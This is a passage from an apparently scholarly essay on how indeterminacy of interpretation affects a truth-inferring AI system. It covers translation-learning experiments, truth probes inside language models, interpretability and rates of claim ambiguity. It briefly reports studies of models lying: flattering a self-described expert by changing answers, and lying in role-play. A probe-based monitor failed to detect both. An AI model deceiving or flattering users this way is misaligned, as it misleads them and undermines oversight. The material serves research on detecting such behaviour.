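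Causal models can also be indeterminate. In the Scientist AI design, a causal model gives each variable an equation that calculates it from its causes. Bengio and colleagues mention two models that their framework cannot tell apart. One calculates an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms, and the other does the reverse. Both fit every possible measurement, and the choice between them seems harmless.

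However, the usual way to answer a "what if" question with a causal model is to set one variable by hand, ignore its own causes and recalculate whatever depends on it. For example, a 10-kilogram sack weighs about 22 pounds. If we set its mass in pounds to 44, the model that calculates kilograms from pounds gives about 20 kilograms, but the model that calculates pounds from kilograms still gives 10, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. No experiment could decide between these answers, since nobody can change a sack's mass in pounds and leave its mass in kilograms alone. The second answer is absurd because the model treats a definition as a cause. Bengio and colleagues attribute the duplicate models to their framework's lack of native support for logical constraints, and they expect to need a framework that handles constraints better. If the system enforced the rule that the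 two numbers must always match, the models would agree again.

Ordinary causal explanations seem less likely to change truth value. "Rex's bark made Tabitha run" keeps its truth value if the relabelling extends to barks, runs and the relation "made". A critic can fairly object that the shifted relation is not causation, and that words like "cause" should refer to something real and natural. Lewis argued this way, holding that some interpretations are more "eligible" than others. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, considers this the best reply available to philosophers who think meaning is whatever the best interpretation assigns. The reply gives a reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation, but it does not identify a sentence about causes whose truth value changes under the shifted one.

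If any relabelling is acceptable, so is one that changes from moment to moment. *The Price of Inscrutability* objects that a language in which this could happen would lack the stability that good inference needs. For example, the argument "Tabitha fears Rex; Rex is black; so Tabitha fears something black" works because "Rex" refers to the same animal both times. If the reference could change between the premises, the argument would resemble one that uses "bank" to mean a river bank at the start and a savings bank at the end.

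This may well be reason enough to reject a philosophical theory, but it matters less for a system that estimates the truth of sentences. Each sentence keeps its truth value under whichever relabelling applies when someone utters it, so the conclusion is still true, even though the usual explanation of why it had to be true no longer works. The system would go wrong only if it repeated the thermometer mistake, by looking up an animal at one step and carrying that animal, instead of the sentence, into a step with a different relabelling.

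### Translations that disagree about what is true

Quine's stronger claim would affect answers directly. In a passage quoted in *On Katz and Indeterminacy of Translation*, he says that rival translation manuals can translate one sentence into two sentences that stand in "no sort of plausible equivalence". One of these translations may be true and the other false.

Poincaré's theories of space may provide an example, though nobody has shown that a rival translation manual could handle both the physics and everyday uses of the same words. Space is finite and has a centre in one theory, and is infinite with no centre in the other. A user who asked whether space has a centre would therefore get a different answer depending on which theory the translator attributed to the speakers. But Bostrom points out that a manual must also translate any everyday uses of the theory's words, such as remarks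 that jumpers shrink or that towns have centres.

He also discusses a geometry example he attributes to Gottlob Frege. In one set of axioms, you can swap the words "point" and "plane" throughout and every axiom stays true. For instance, any three points that are not in a line lie on exactly one plane, and any three planes that do not share a line meet in exactly one point. A reader who had only the axioms could not tell which word was which. But as Robert Kirk observed, this is because the axioms leave both words uninterpreted. The words can be told apart once someone looks at a dot and calls it a "point".

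Both examples work only for a fragment of a language. Bostrom wrote in 1995 that philosophers were still waiting for a full-scale example. The lack of one is only weak evidence against Quine, since building a complete rival manual for a real language would be an enormous job with little reward. But without full-scale examples, nobody can say how often such manuals would conflict, or about what.

### Massey's upside-down manuals

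Gerald Massey came closest to a complete example, though for an artificial language that covers only part of English. As Jackman (2000) explains in *Indeterminacy and Assertion*, the translator swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", replaces every predicate with its opposite, and leaves "not" alone, so "All rabbits are vegetarians" becomes "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians". To make this fit what people do, the translator treats every assertion as a denial. Bostrom describes two variants. In one, the speaker is denying the negation of what he seems to assert. In the other, which Massey called Cretan, the speaker does assert the translated sentence, but he is lying.

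The ordinary translator hears that all rabbits are vegetarians. The upside-down translator hears a denial that some are not, and if she trusts it, she also concludes that all of them are. The Cretan translator hears a lie that some are not, and concludes the same. The three manuals differ on every sentence, but used consistently, they lead to the same conclusions about rabbits, so choosing between them would not change an answer.

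A rival interpretation does harm when only half of it is used. A translator who reverses the meaning of every sentence but still takes the sentences as honest assertions will get everything wrong. This matters for Scientist AI because its records can already state that somebody asserted x before the system works out what x means. A reading that reversed the meaning of x would then make nearly every speaker mistaken about nearly everything. Anchors and a prior in favour of accurate sources are there to rule out this swap of true and false.

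Most critics dispute that assertion and denial are interchangeable. Bostrom compares Massey's manuals to a theory on which dropped objects fall upwards, where "upwards" is defined as downwards. Jackman imagines an observer who says that two chess players are playing anti-chess, a game won by being checkmated, and that both are trying to lose. This description fits every move, but winning is just what players try to do, so it is doubtful that the observer has described a different game. Jackman thinks that truth is tied to assertion in the same way, and that we recognise assertion by how people behave.

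Massey replied that such reversals do happen. One of his cases was a friend of John Searle's who believed all his life that "hoi polloi" meant the elite and that other people generally used it ironically. The two errors cancelled out, and nobody noticed. Jackman answers that a challenge would have exposed the friend, because a speaker who means a remark literally will defend it, while an ironist will say that the listener has misunderstood. Massey's other case was a ceremonial language of the Walbiri people of central Australia. He said its speakers replace every expression with its opposite. Jackman checked Massey's source, a 1971 study by Hale, and found little support for this. The "opposites" were pairs such as two kinds of eucalyptus, commands remained commands, and one guardian gave a running translation. A complete reversal would also have sounded exactly like ordinary Walbiri, which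 would have defeated the purpose.

Hitchcock (1992), in *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation*, defends Massey by answering Kirk's objections to the manuals. *Permutation or Translation* (1995) uses the dispute to argue that Quine had stated two different theses under one name. But even if Massey were completely right, the conclusions about rabbits would not change. The "hoi polloi" case is more worrying in practice, because a system that took the word to mean the elite and missed the supposed irony would draw the wrong conclusion from an ordinary sentence. Rival interpretations like this one, or like the two senses of "fish", can change whether a sentence is true, and they require only one odd word rather than a manual for a whole language.

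### Unsettled meanings make beliefs unsettled

Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, worked out what would follow for beliefs if equally good translation manuals could give the same sentence translations that differ in truth. Suppose a speaker sincerely accepts a sentence S, which one good manual translates as A and an equally good one translates as B. If A is a correct translation, believing S is the same as believing A, and the same reasoning applies to B. Believing A is then the same as believing B, even if A is true and B is false. Quine did not retreat from this conclusion, and doubted that it was even meaningful to ask which of the two the speaker believed.

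How a system interprets one claim can change its estimate of the source's reliability, and therefore its answers about the source's other claims, even unambiguous ones. Suppose a source has made ten claims that the system can check. Nine are right on any interpretation, and the tenth is right if it means A and wrong if it means B. A common rule for estimating accuracy adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 11 out of 12, or 92%, under A and 10 out of 12, or 83%, under B. If the source then makes an unambiguous yes-or-no claim on which the system has no other evidence and no initial leaning, the probability that the claim is true is 92% under A and 83% under B.

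Darmstadter himself thought that such cases would be unstable, because people need to predict one another. He supposed that we do this by imagining what we would do if we accepted the same sentences as the other person. If two speakers, X and Y, both accept a sentence S but are in different brain states when they do, X will imagine the state that goes with S for him, and so get Y's state wrong. Learning which other sentences Y accepts does not always help, because each one can only narrow the range of states that X considers, and he may have excluded Y's actual state at the start. X's predictions will then sometimes fail, and Darmstadter expected speakers to drift towards a shared understanding that avoided these failures. He made a similar argument about bilingual people, who need a common system of translation to combine what someone says in one language with what she says in the other.

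This reasoning shows that X is wrong about Y's brain state, but not that he is wrong about what Y will do. Two different brain states could always lead to the same actions, and Quine's problem is hardest to escape in those cases. Darmstadter admitted that his arguments were "far too weak" to settle the matter and claimed only to have made his conclusion somewhat probable. But he was right that behaviour can distinguish between interpretations that fit a person's words equally well. If a man says that a bridge is "safe" and then refuses to walk across it, his refusal is evidence about what he meant or whether he believed it. A system that reads only what people assert will miss much of this evidence.

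### How far a rival can move an answer

The damage that a surviving rival does depends on its weight and on how much it disagrees. Let w be the probability that the system still gives the rival after using all its data. Let a be the answer to a question on the favoured interpretation, and b the answer on the rival. If the system averages over the two, then

answer = (1 − w) × a + w × b = a + w × (b − a)

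The rival therefore changes the answer by w × (b − a). Both a and b are probabilities, so they differ by at most one, and the answer changes by at most w. With several rivals, the changes add up to at most the rivals' combined weight.

For a pure redescription, b equals a and the shift is zero, even if w is one half. The same rival can change the answer to one question but not to another. Both senses of "fish" give the same answer to whether whales live in the sea, but not to whether the woman's remark was true. After her five answers about octopuses and other sea creatures, the listener who began at even odds gives the zoologist's sense a weight of about 0.1%. This lowers the probability that her remark was true from 100% to 99.9%, a change hardly anyone would care about.

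They would care if a decision depended on very small probabilities. Suppose a factory's safety system refuses any instruction whose chance of serious harm is above one in a million, and a manager writes "flush the tank". She almost certainly means that someone should rinse it with water, which has a one in ten million chance of causing serious harm. She might conceivably mean that someone should empty it into the river, which has a one in two chance. If the system gives the river reading a weight of one in 10,000, then

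answer = 0.9999 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00005

This is 50 in a million, or 50 times the limit, so the system refuses a harmless instruction. The answer has moved by only 0.005 percentage points, well within the bound of w, but it is about 500 times what it would have been without the rival. To stay under the limit, the system would have to reduce the weight of the river reading below 1.8 in a million, which means odds of about 555,000 to one against it. Starting from even odds, that takes ten independent pieces of evidence that each favour rinsing by four to one, whereas five were more than enough in the whale example.

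The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the manager did mean the river, and the system gives that reading a weight of only one in a million. It then estimates the harm at about 0.6 in a million, which is under the limit, and approves an instruction with an even chance of disaster. The rival has still moved the answer by less than w, but that shift is measured from the answer under the reading the system favours, not the one the speaker intended. Bengio and colleagues address this error by requiring semantic coverage, which means that the system must never confidently exclude the intended reading without good evidence. With a limit of one in a million, "confidently" excluding a reading has to include giving it a weight that almost any other application would round to zero.

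## What have experiments with AI systems found?

Experiments show that a learner can settle on a wrong interpretation that fits all its evidence, and that it can often avoid this by choosing its evidence well. The clearest demonstration is *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026), in which a program has to work out what six words in an invented language mean. Cordella and Cappelli made up the words, so they could check every translation. The title comes from an apocryphal story in which members of Captain Cook's expedition asked for the name of an animal and wrote down the answer, with no way of knowing what question the local speaker thought he was answering.

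### Learning an invented language

The program's world has 32 scenes. Each contains one to four shapes, which are triangles or circles, red or blue, and moving fast or still. Cordella and Cappelli built two languages that divide these scenes differently. The "human" language has separate words for shape, colour and motion, and none for number. The "alien" language, which the program has to learn, combines colour and motion in single words. "Zumu" means red and fast, and three other words cover the remaining combinations. The alien language also has words for an even number of shapes ("tak") and an odd number ("tin"), but none for shape.

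Claude Haiku 4.5 can play the speaker of the human language and GPT-4o-mini the speaker of the alien one, but the main results come from a script that applied the alien dictionary perfectly. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the script in ten runs, the outcomes were identical.

For each word, the program starts with 32 possible meanings: any one property, such as "red", or any two together, such as "red and fast". Whenever the speaker describes a scene, the program rules out every meaning that doesn't fit. If the speaker uses "zumu" for a fast red triangle, the program rules out "blue" and "red and still" but keeps "red and fast" and "red and triangle". Those two meanings differ only for fast red circles and still red triangles, which make up eight of the 32 scenes. If the program never sees any of those eight, it can't tell the two meanings apart.

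Before accepting a translation, the program tests it by picking a scene, recording a prediction of whether the speaker will use the word, and then checking the speaker's answer. When the program picked these scenes at random, 12 of 50 runs ended with an accepted translation that was wrong, but no runs did when it picked the scenes that most evenly split the meanings not yet ruled out.

Choosing scenes this way was safer but slightly reduced the number of correct translations, from 209 to 203 out of 300. The number fell because a failed test stopped the program from accepting a word, even though the test also corrected the list of possible meanings. A second round of tests for the words still undecided raised the total to 236, again without a mistake. With no mistakes in 300 attempts, the error rate is below 1% per word with 95% confidence. With randomly chosen scenes, the second round translated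 only ten more words and got one wrong, taking "zumu" to mean "red and triangle". The word had come up in only one test that round, for a fast red triangle, which fits both that meaning and the correct one.

### Planted traps, noise and missing meanings

Cordella and Cappelli also ran tests designed to mislead. In one, they showed the program only the 24 scenes on which "red and fast" and "red and triangle" agree. Two simpler learners that used whatever scenes they were given chose the wrong meaning in all 50 runs. One of them made no statistical error. It eliminated every meaning that the evidence ruled out, then broke the tie with a fixed rule meant to favour simple meanings, and that rule picked the wrong one every time. A Bayesian system's prior could also lead it to the wrong meaning when the evidence fits both equally well.

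The full program did better because it could construct scenes outside the 24. It eliminated the false meaning in every run, after an average of about 41 exchanges. It then translated the word correctly in 28 runs and left its meaning undecided in 22. Cordella and Cappelli then removed the other eight scenes from the world, so that no question could separate the two meanings. In nine of 50 runs, the program reported that "zumu" meant either "red and fast" or "red and triangle", and in the other 41 it gave no translation. In a similar test with "tin", it gave no translation in any run.

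Next, they made the speaker unreliable, so that it sometimes left out a word that applied or added one that didn't. The table gives the results for 300 words at each level of noise.

| Chance of a slip, per word | Correct | Wrong | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 236 | 0 | 64 |
| 2% | 177 | 0 | 123 |
| 5% | 119 | 4 | 177 |
| 10% | 58 | 5 | 237 |

At the highest level, nearly half of the speaker's descriptions contained a slip, and the program mostly gave up instead of guessing. It accepted only 63 translations, but five of those (8%) were wrong, and a user would have relied on them.

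Two other words had meanings that were not on the program's list. "Nur" applies when a scene has more shapes than the one before, and "gumo" applies to an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. The program left both words open in all 30 runs. It could then ask a language model to suggest new meanings, which it tested in the usual way. It solved 18% of these cases with suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72% with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted no wrong translations with either model.

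The program detected that it needed help because the speaker's usage had ruled out every meaning on its list. If one of those meanings had happened to fit every scene it was given, it would not have detected the problem.

These results come from a very small world. Cordella and Cappelli did not test vague words, ordinary ambiguity or speakers who deceive. Their speakers have no false beliefs. The program observes each scene directly and can assume that the speaker sees it too, so it does not have to work out what the speaker believes, which is half of Davidson's problem. Random slips do not reproduce the effect of a mistaken belief, which would distort a speaker's usage in the same direction every time.

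The other big difference is that the program can ask questions. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset can't choose its evidence during training and learns only from what people happened to write. It is closer to the learners that couldn't choose their scenes, though it has far more examples. Its designers could partly compensate by finding statements on which rival meanings differ and collecting new observations about them before the next round of training.

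### Looking for truth inside a language model

Researchers have also tried to find out what a language model treats as true by looking inside it. As the model processes a sentence, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for whether the sentence is true. Researchers usually train probes on sentences that people have labelled true or false, but people can't label a sentence if they don't know whether it is true.

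Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to manage without labels, called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the two statements probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), and training adjusts it to minimise the sum of two penalties:

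penalty for inconsistency = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)²

penalty for indecision = (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first penalty is zero when the probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow the probe to assign 0.5 to everything, so the second penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's accuracy. The penalties don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because of the same symmetry between true and false that affects reports from sources. Burns and colleagues used whichever direction scored better.

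The penalties leave much more undetermined than the direction. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have penalties as low as a probe for truth. For example, suppose a probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and does the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both penalties are zero, and a probe for truth can't do better.

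The proof shows that such probes are possible but doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice, whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

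Alice's opinions are a more serious problem for a truth-inferring system than the random word "banana". A random word would fail most of the consistency tests that Bengio and colleagues expect to be applied to a truth variable. But Alice's opinions could all be consistent with one another, and a consistent set of false beliefs passes any test of logic. To distinguish her opinions from the truth, a system needs anchors on which she is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated methods would have the same problem.

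### Better results without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another, each of which the language model can easily predict from the others. The researchers then train the model on those labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. For checking solutions to school maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0% respectively. People find it hard to judge which of two blog posts a man wrote. They were right 60% of the time, and the method was right about 80% of the time.

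The method works only for concepts that are already natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests this is because the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model's prior. If so, the method chooses between rival sets of labels much as Scientist AI would choose between rival interpretations when the evidence is neutral, and it gets truth right if truth is the simplest pattern available.

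Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how features unrelated to truth affect a range of methods on two Llama 3.1 models. The methods included contrast-consistent search and one that needs less computation than Wen and colleagues' method but produces labels about as accurate. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

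The results were worse on political statements. The prompt was about whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Canavan and colleagues think this is because political leaning is more prominent than accuracy inside the model.

They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that a liberal or a conservative might make. A method should ideally score these judgements near the middle of the scale, but every method without full labels scored them about as decisively as the maths solutions. A system with this fault that infers truth from what people say would report little remaining ambiguity about contested claims, and users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to distrust.

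### One direction for truth, or several?

Labels help, but a probe trained on them can still learn something that only resembles truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer of the network onwards. On negated statements, however, the probes for layers 4 to 10 almost always rated true statements as false and false ones as true. A probe that ignored the word "not" would make this mistake. Probes for the middle layers handled negation well.

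Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a broader test on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the type of statement it was trained on and also did well on the other four.

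The same probes nearly failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55 on each. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. The score on this second test fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should score close to 0 because the labels are reversed, nor a probe for doing what the user expects, which should score close to 1.

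Ying and colleagues found evidence that the model does have a general representation of truth. When they trained a single probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They concluded that a model contains truth "directions" (weighted combinations of activations) that range from those that work for every type of statement to those that work for only a few or just one. After removing the general directions, they still found others that were accurate for one type of statement and close to guessing on the rest.

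The reason is the same as for "zumu". On ordinary factual statements, "true" and "what one would expect to hear" nearly always coincide, so a probe trained on them could detect either or a mixture of both. The joint training worked because it included labelled cases where the two differ. Ying and colleagues warn that even a probe with broad training might still miss a new form of deception.

They found a measure of similarity between two probes that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe for one type of statement will work on another. However, calculating it requires a probe trained on labeled statements of the second type, so the measure can't show whether a probe will work on questions that nobody can check.

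Further training can also change how a model represents truth. Probes trained on factual, fictional, logical and definitional statements scored 0.74 at spotting flattery in the original 70B model, but 0.62 after its developers trained it into a chat assistant. A probe that worked on one version of a system may therefore need to be retested on the next.

All these probes are designed to detect what a model represents as true, which may differ from what is true. Scientist AI is meant to output its probabilities explicitly, so its users would not need probes to find them. But its designers would still need to check that a variable named "x is true" represents the truth of x rather than something that nearly always accompanies it, such as what experts say about x.

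### Can two explanations of a network both be right?

Some researchers try to explain a network's whole computation as a simple algorithm and identify the neurons that carry out each step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether there is only one such explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logical functions such as "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Even this function can be computed by several algorithms. One algorithm checks that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for A without B and for B without A.

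In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively and found 85 different parts that could each compute the function perfectly alone. Each part allowed an average of about 536 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and altering neurons' activations to find neurons that behaved as the algorithm predicts. With only two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

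Bigger networks had more explanations. The median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. The number fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four functions. This suggests that having a network learn more functions can rule out some explanations of it, as more evidence can rule out some interpretations of a speaker.

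Since all these explanations give the right outputs, any of them can be used to predict what the network will output. The choice matters more to someone who wants to change the network, because disabling the neurons in one explanation may leave a different part of the network performing the same function.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved an even more extreme result. Researchers match a network to an algorithm by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then every network that performs a task matches every algorithm for it, under fairly mild assumptions that include no layer losing information about the input.

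Their experiments went further than the theorem. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a complicated enough map, they could match an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained language models with random settings. The match evidently came from the map, much as McCarthy's stock-market reading of Chinese came from its special rules.

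The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which just add up weighted activations. This keeps the result from being trivial but doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the network had learned the task. There is also some evidence that the restriction suits real language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that it stores non-linearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do so. But Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations even when they tied each logic gate to a single neuron.

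Stronger assumptions can come close to a guarantee. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) contains a theorem about models that explain observations by hidden factors. It assumes that the models agree on which factors depend on which, that each factor has at least one observable effect depending on no other factor, and that these effects are linear. Two models that fit the observations equally well can then differ only in the scale on which they measure each factor:

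value in one model = α × value in the other + β, where α is not zero

Under these assumptions, the remaining rivals are mostly harmless, like Davidson's two temperature scales. But α can be negative, which reverses the scale. If the factor were the truth of a claim, the theorem would not determine which end meant "true". The assumptions are also hard to meet in language, since few things people say depend on only one hidden factor.

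### A log of what a system believes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) hopes that researchers will eventually be able to read off an AI system's beliefs and goals, a process he calls thought logging. For a chess program, a log might record the goal of winning the game and a belief, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. The log would have to contain whole thoughts and not just a list of active concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

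Chalmers sees this as a more practical version of Lewis's problem about Karl, because researchers can know nearly everything about the computation inside an AI system. They would still need a theory of which internal states amount to which beliefs. Chalmers draws on two ideas for such a theory. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as when a neuron that fires in response to cats represents cats. The other is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it. He grants that theories based on use alone "often leave many indeterminacies", and notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two ideas.

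The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects that there may be no unique log of an AI system's beliefs and goals. If beliefs and goals are whatever makes best sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation, as Davidson thought, then several incompatible sets of them might make equally good sense. The log's contents would then depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that supporters of thought logging must either give up Davidson's approach or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

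The chess program shows how the objection could work. A rival log might record that the program wants to lose and believes that the queen move will lose, which makes the move just as reasonable. But suppose that the internal state recorded as this belief usually occurs in games that the program goes on to win. By Chalmers's first idea, the state then carries information about winning. The rival log therefore implies that the program is wrong about nearly every game, which is a good reason to reject the log.

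The reply depends on knowing who won. Chalmers points out that probes need this kind of ground truth, which is easy to get for a board game but much harder to get in realistic settings. Researchers may have no outcome to compare with a belief about a contested question, and the case for one log over another would then rest on use and on general assumptions about what similar systems tend to believe. A logging program could still record every candidate it could not rule out, as Cordella and Cappelli's program did with "zumu", but the record would include the right one only if the program had considered it.

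## How often is the reading of an ordinary statement unsettled?

Measured rates of ambiguity range from about one statement in a thousand to more than half. Most of the variation comes from how much context readers get and whether researchers count a second reading that doesn't change the verdict.

### Turning text into claims that can be checked

A system that infers truth from text has to turn that text into statements that are either true or false. Claim extractors already do something similar by breaking a text into short statements that a fact-checker can verify one at a time. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) built a claim extractor called Claimify and ran it on 6,490 sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

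Claimify uses a language model to discard anything nobody could check, such as advice and opinion. The model then looks for words that could refer to several things and for grammar that allows two readings. It checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, and it can use the user's question and the five preceding sentences to do so. If they wouldn't agree, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

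Claimify could not resolve a list item about "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi". Taniguchi could have announced the winner or been the winner. Anyone who knows that he designed the mascots for the Tokyo Olympics can tell that he won, but Claimify relies on the question and the surrounding text. A system trained on much of the web would have learned that fact, so it could probably resolve some of the sentences that Claimify leaves unresolved.

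Metropolitansky and Larson did not publish the share of sentences that were unresolvable, but their other figures give a range. For one test they removed 590 sentences (9%) that were either unresolvable or invalid, such as headings and fragments. Invalid sentences made up about 8% of the total, so the unresolvable share is about 1% if the two groups don't overlap, and could be as high as 9% if every invalid sentence was also unresolvable. The two groups probably overlap somewhat, since four of the six unresolvable examples they print are fragments from lists. They left testing how accurately the model detects ambiguity to future work.

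Extraction can also create ambiguity that the original text didn't have. Microsoft Research's blog post *Claimify* (2025) gives the example of a claim that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers. A fact-checker would probably call this false, because the organisation aims to reduce such barriers. But the original sentence said that it had supported them when member countries failed to meet their obligations, which is true. A truth variable that kept only the claim without its condition would run the same risk.

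Metropolitansky and Larson took about 50,000 claims from four extractors and had a language model add any missing context. They searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. Between 84% and 90% of the claims lacked some context, depending on the extractor, but adding it changed the verdict for only 11.5% to 13.5%. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of missing context, because the two versions led to different search results, and a longer claim has more details that may be unsupported.

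*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes an extractor that also stops when the context leaves several reasonable meanings. The check in *TriQua* (2026) is more lenient. It passes a claim that mentions "other conferences" if the source is equally vague about which ones. This keeps the claim faithful to the source, but the check does not count the ambiguity.

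### What context settles

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document that might or might not support it. They first showed a language model the statements without the documents and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is. Nobody checked how many of the discarded statements the documents would have clarified, but they would presumably have clarified most of the ones like this.

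After further filtering, 1,749 statements remained. The researchers examined 344 of these by hand, choosing cases where a model had disagreed with the official answer and given plausible reasons. Even with the document in front of them, they judged 159 statements ambiguous, or 9.1% of the 1,749. The figure could be higher, since nobody re-examined the other 1,405.

Only 30% of the ambiguous cases, or less than 3% of all the statements, were ambiguous mainly because the wording was vague or allowed several readings. In others, the document left something out, or the reader needed outside knowledge, for example that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. In a few, it was unclear whether a figure like 1000.3 supported a claim of 1000.

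Annotators have more trouble agreeing on informal and subjective claims. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), annotators tried to verify medical claims from social media. One patient wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some annotators took to mean reducing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping menstruation altogether. Extra notes meant to narrow the interpretation did not resolve the disagreement. In *FECT* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated claims about customer service calls. They could agree on a customer's satisfaction when the customer's messages implied it, but not when they had to make assumptions about someone's feelings or about how two things were related. Neither paper reports how often such disagreements occur.

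### When fact-checkers disagree

Fact-checkers sometimes check the same claim independently, and they might reach different verdicts partly because they read it differently. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 articles from the American site Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact. Both sites had checked 749 of the same claims, and they gave different ratings to 228 of them (30%).

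Lee and colleagues then went through the 228 differing ratings by hand. In 98 cases the sites used different scales, since Snopes has labels such as "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 57 the claims were similar but not identical. In another 59 the sites focused on different things. For example, both agreed that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim "False", but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because the budgets for their offices had gone up. In nearly all the remaining cases, the sites had checked the claims at different times.

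That left one real contradiction, over the meaning of the word "anyone". As Poynter (2023) explains, Snopes and PolitiFact were checking whether the presidential candidate Ben Carson had said that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it "Mostly False".

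One case in 749 is 0.1%, which probably understates the rate of unsettled readings. A difference in focus can also be a difference over what a claim means, such as whether a "pay rise" includes a bigger office budget. Adding the 59 cases of this kind gives 60 out of 749, or 8%.

Other comparisons found about as much disagreement as Lee and colleagues did before they looked into the causes. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In one, two American organisations agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims (64%). In the other, which covered five Brazilian organisations, verdicts agreed in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks (68%). According to Lee and colleagues, the American pair mostly agreed about obvious truths and falsehoods, and had more trouble with statements in the middle of the scale. Altuncu and colleagues also identified 2,977 claims that more than one organisation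 had checked, enough for a much larger comparison, but did not calculate an agreement rate.

### Questions designed to have one answer

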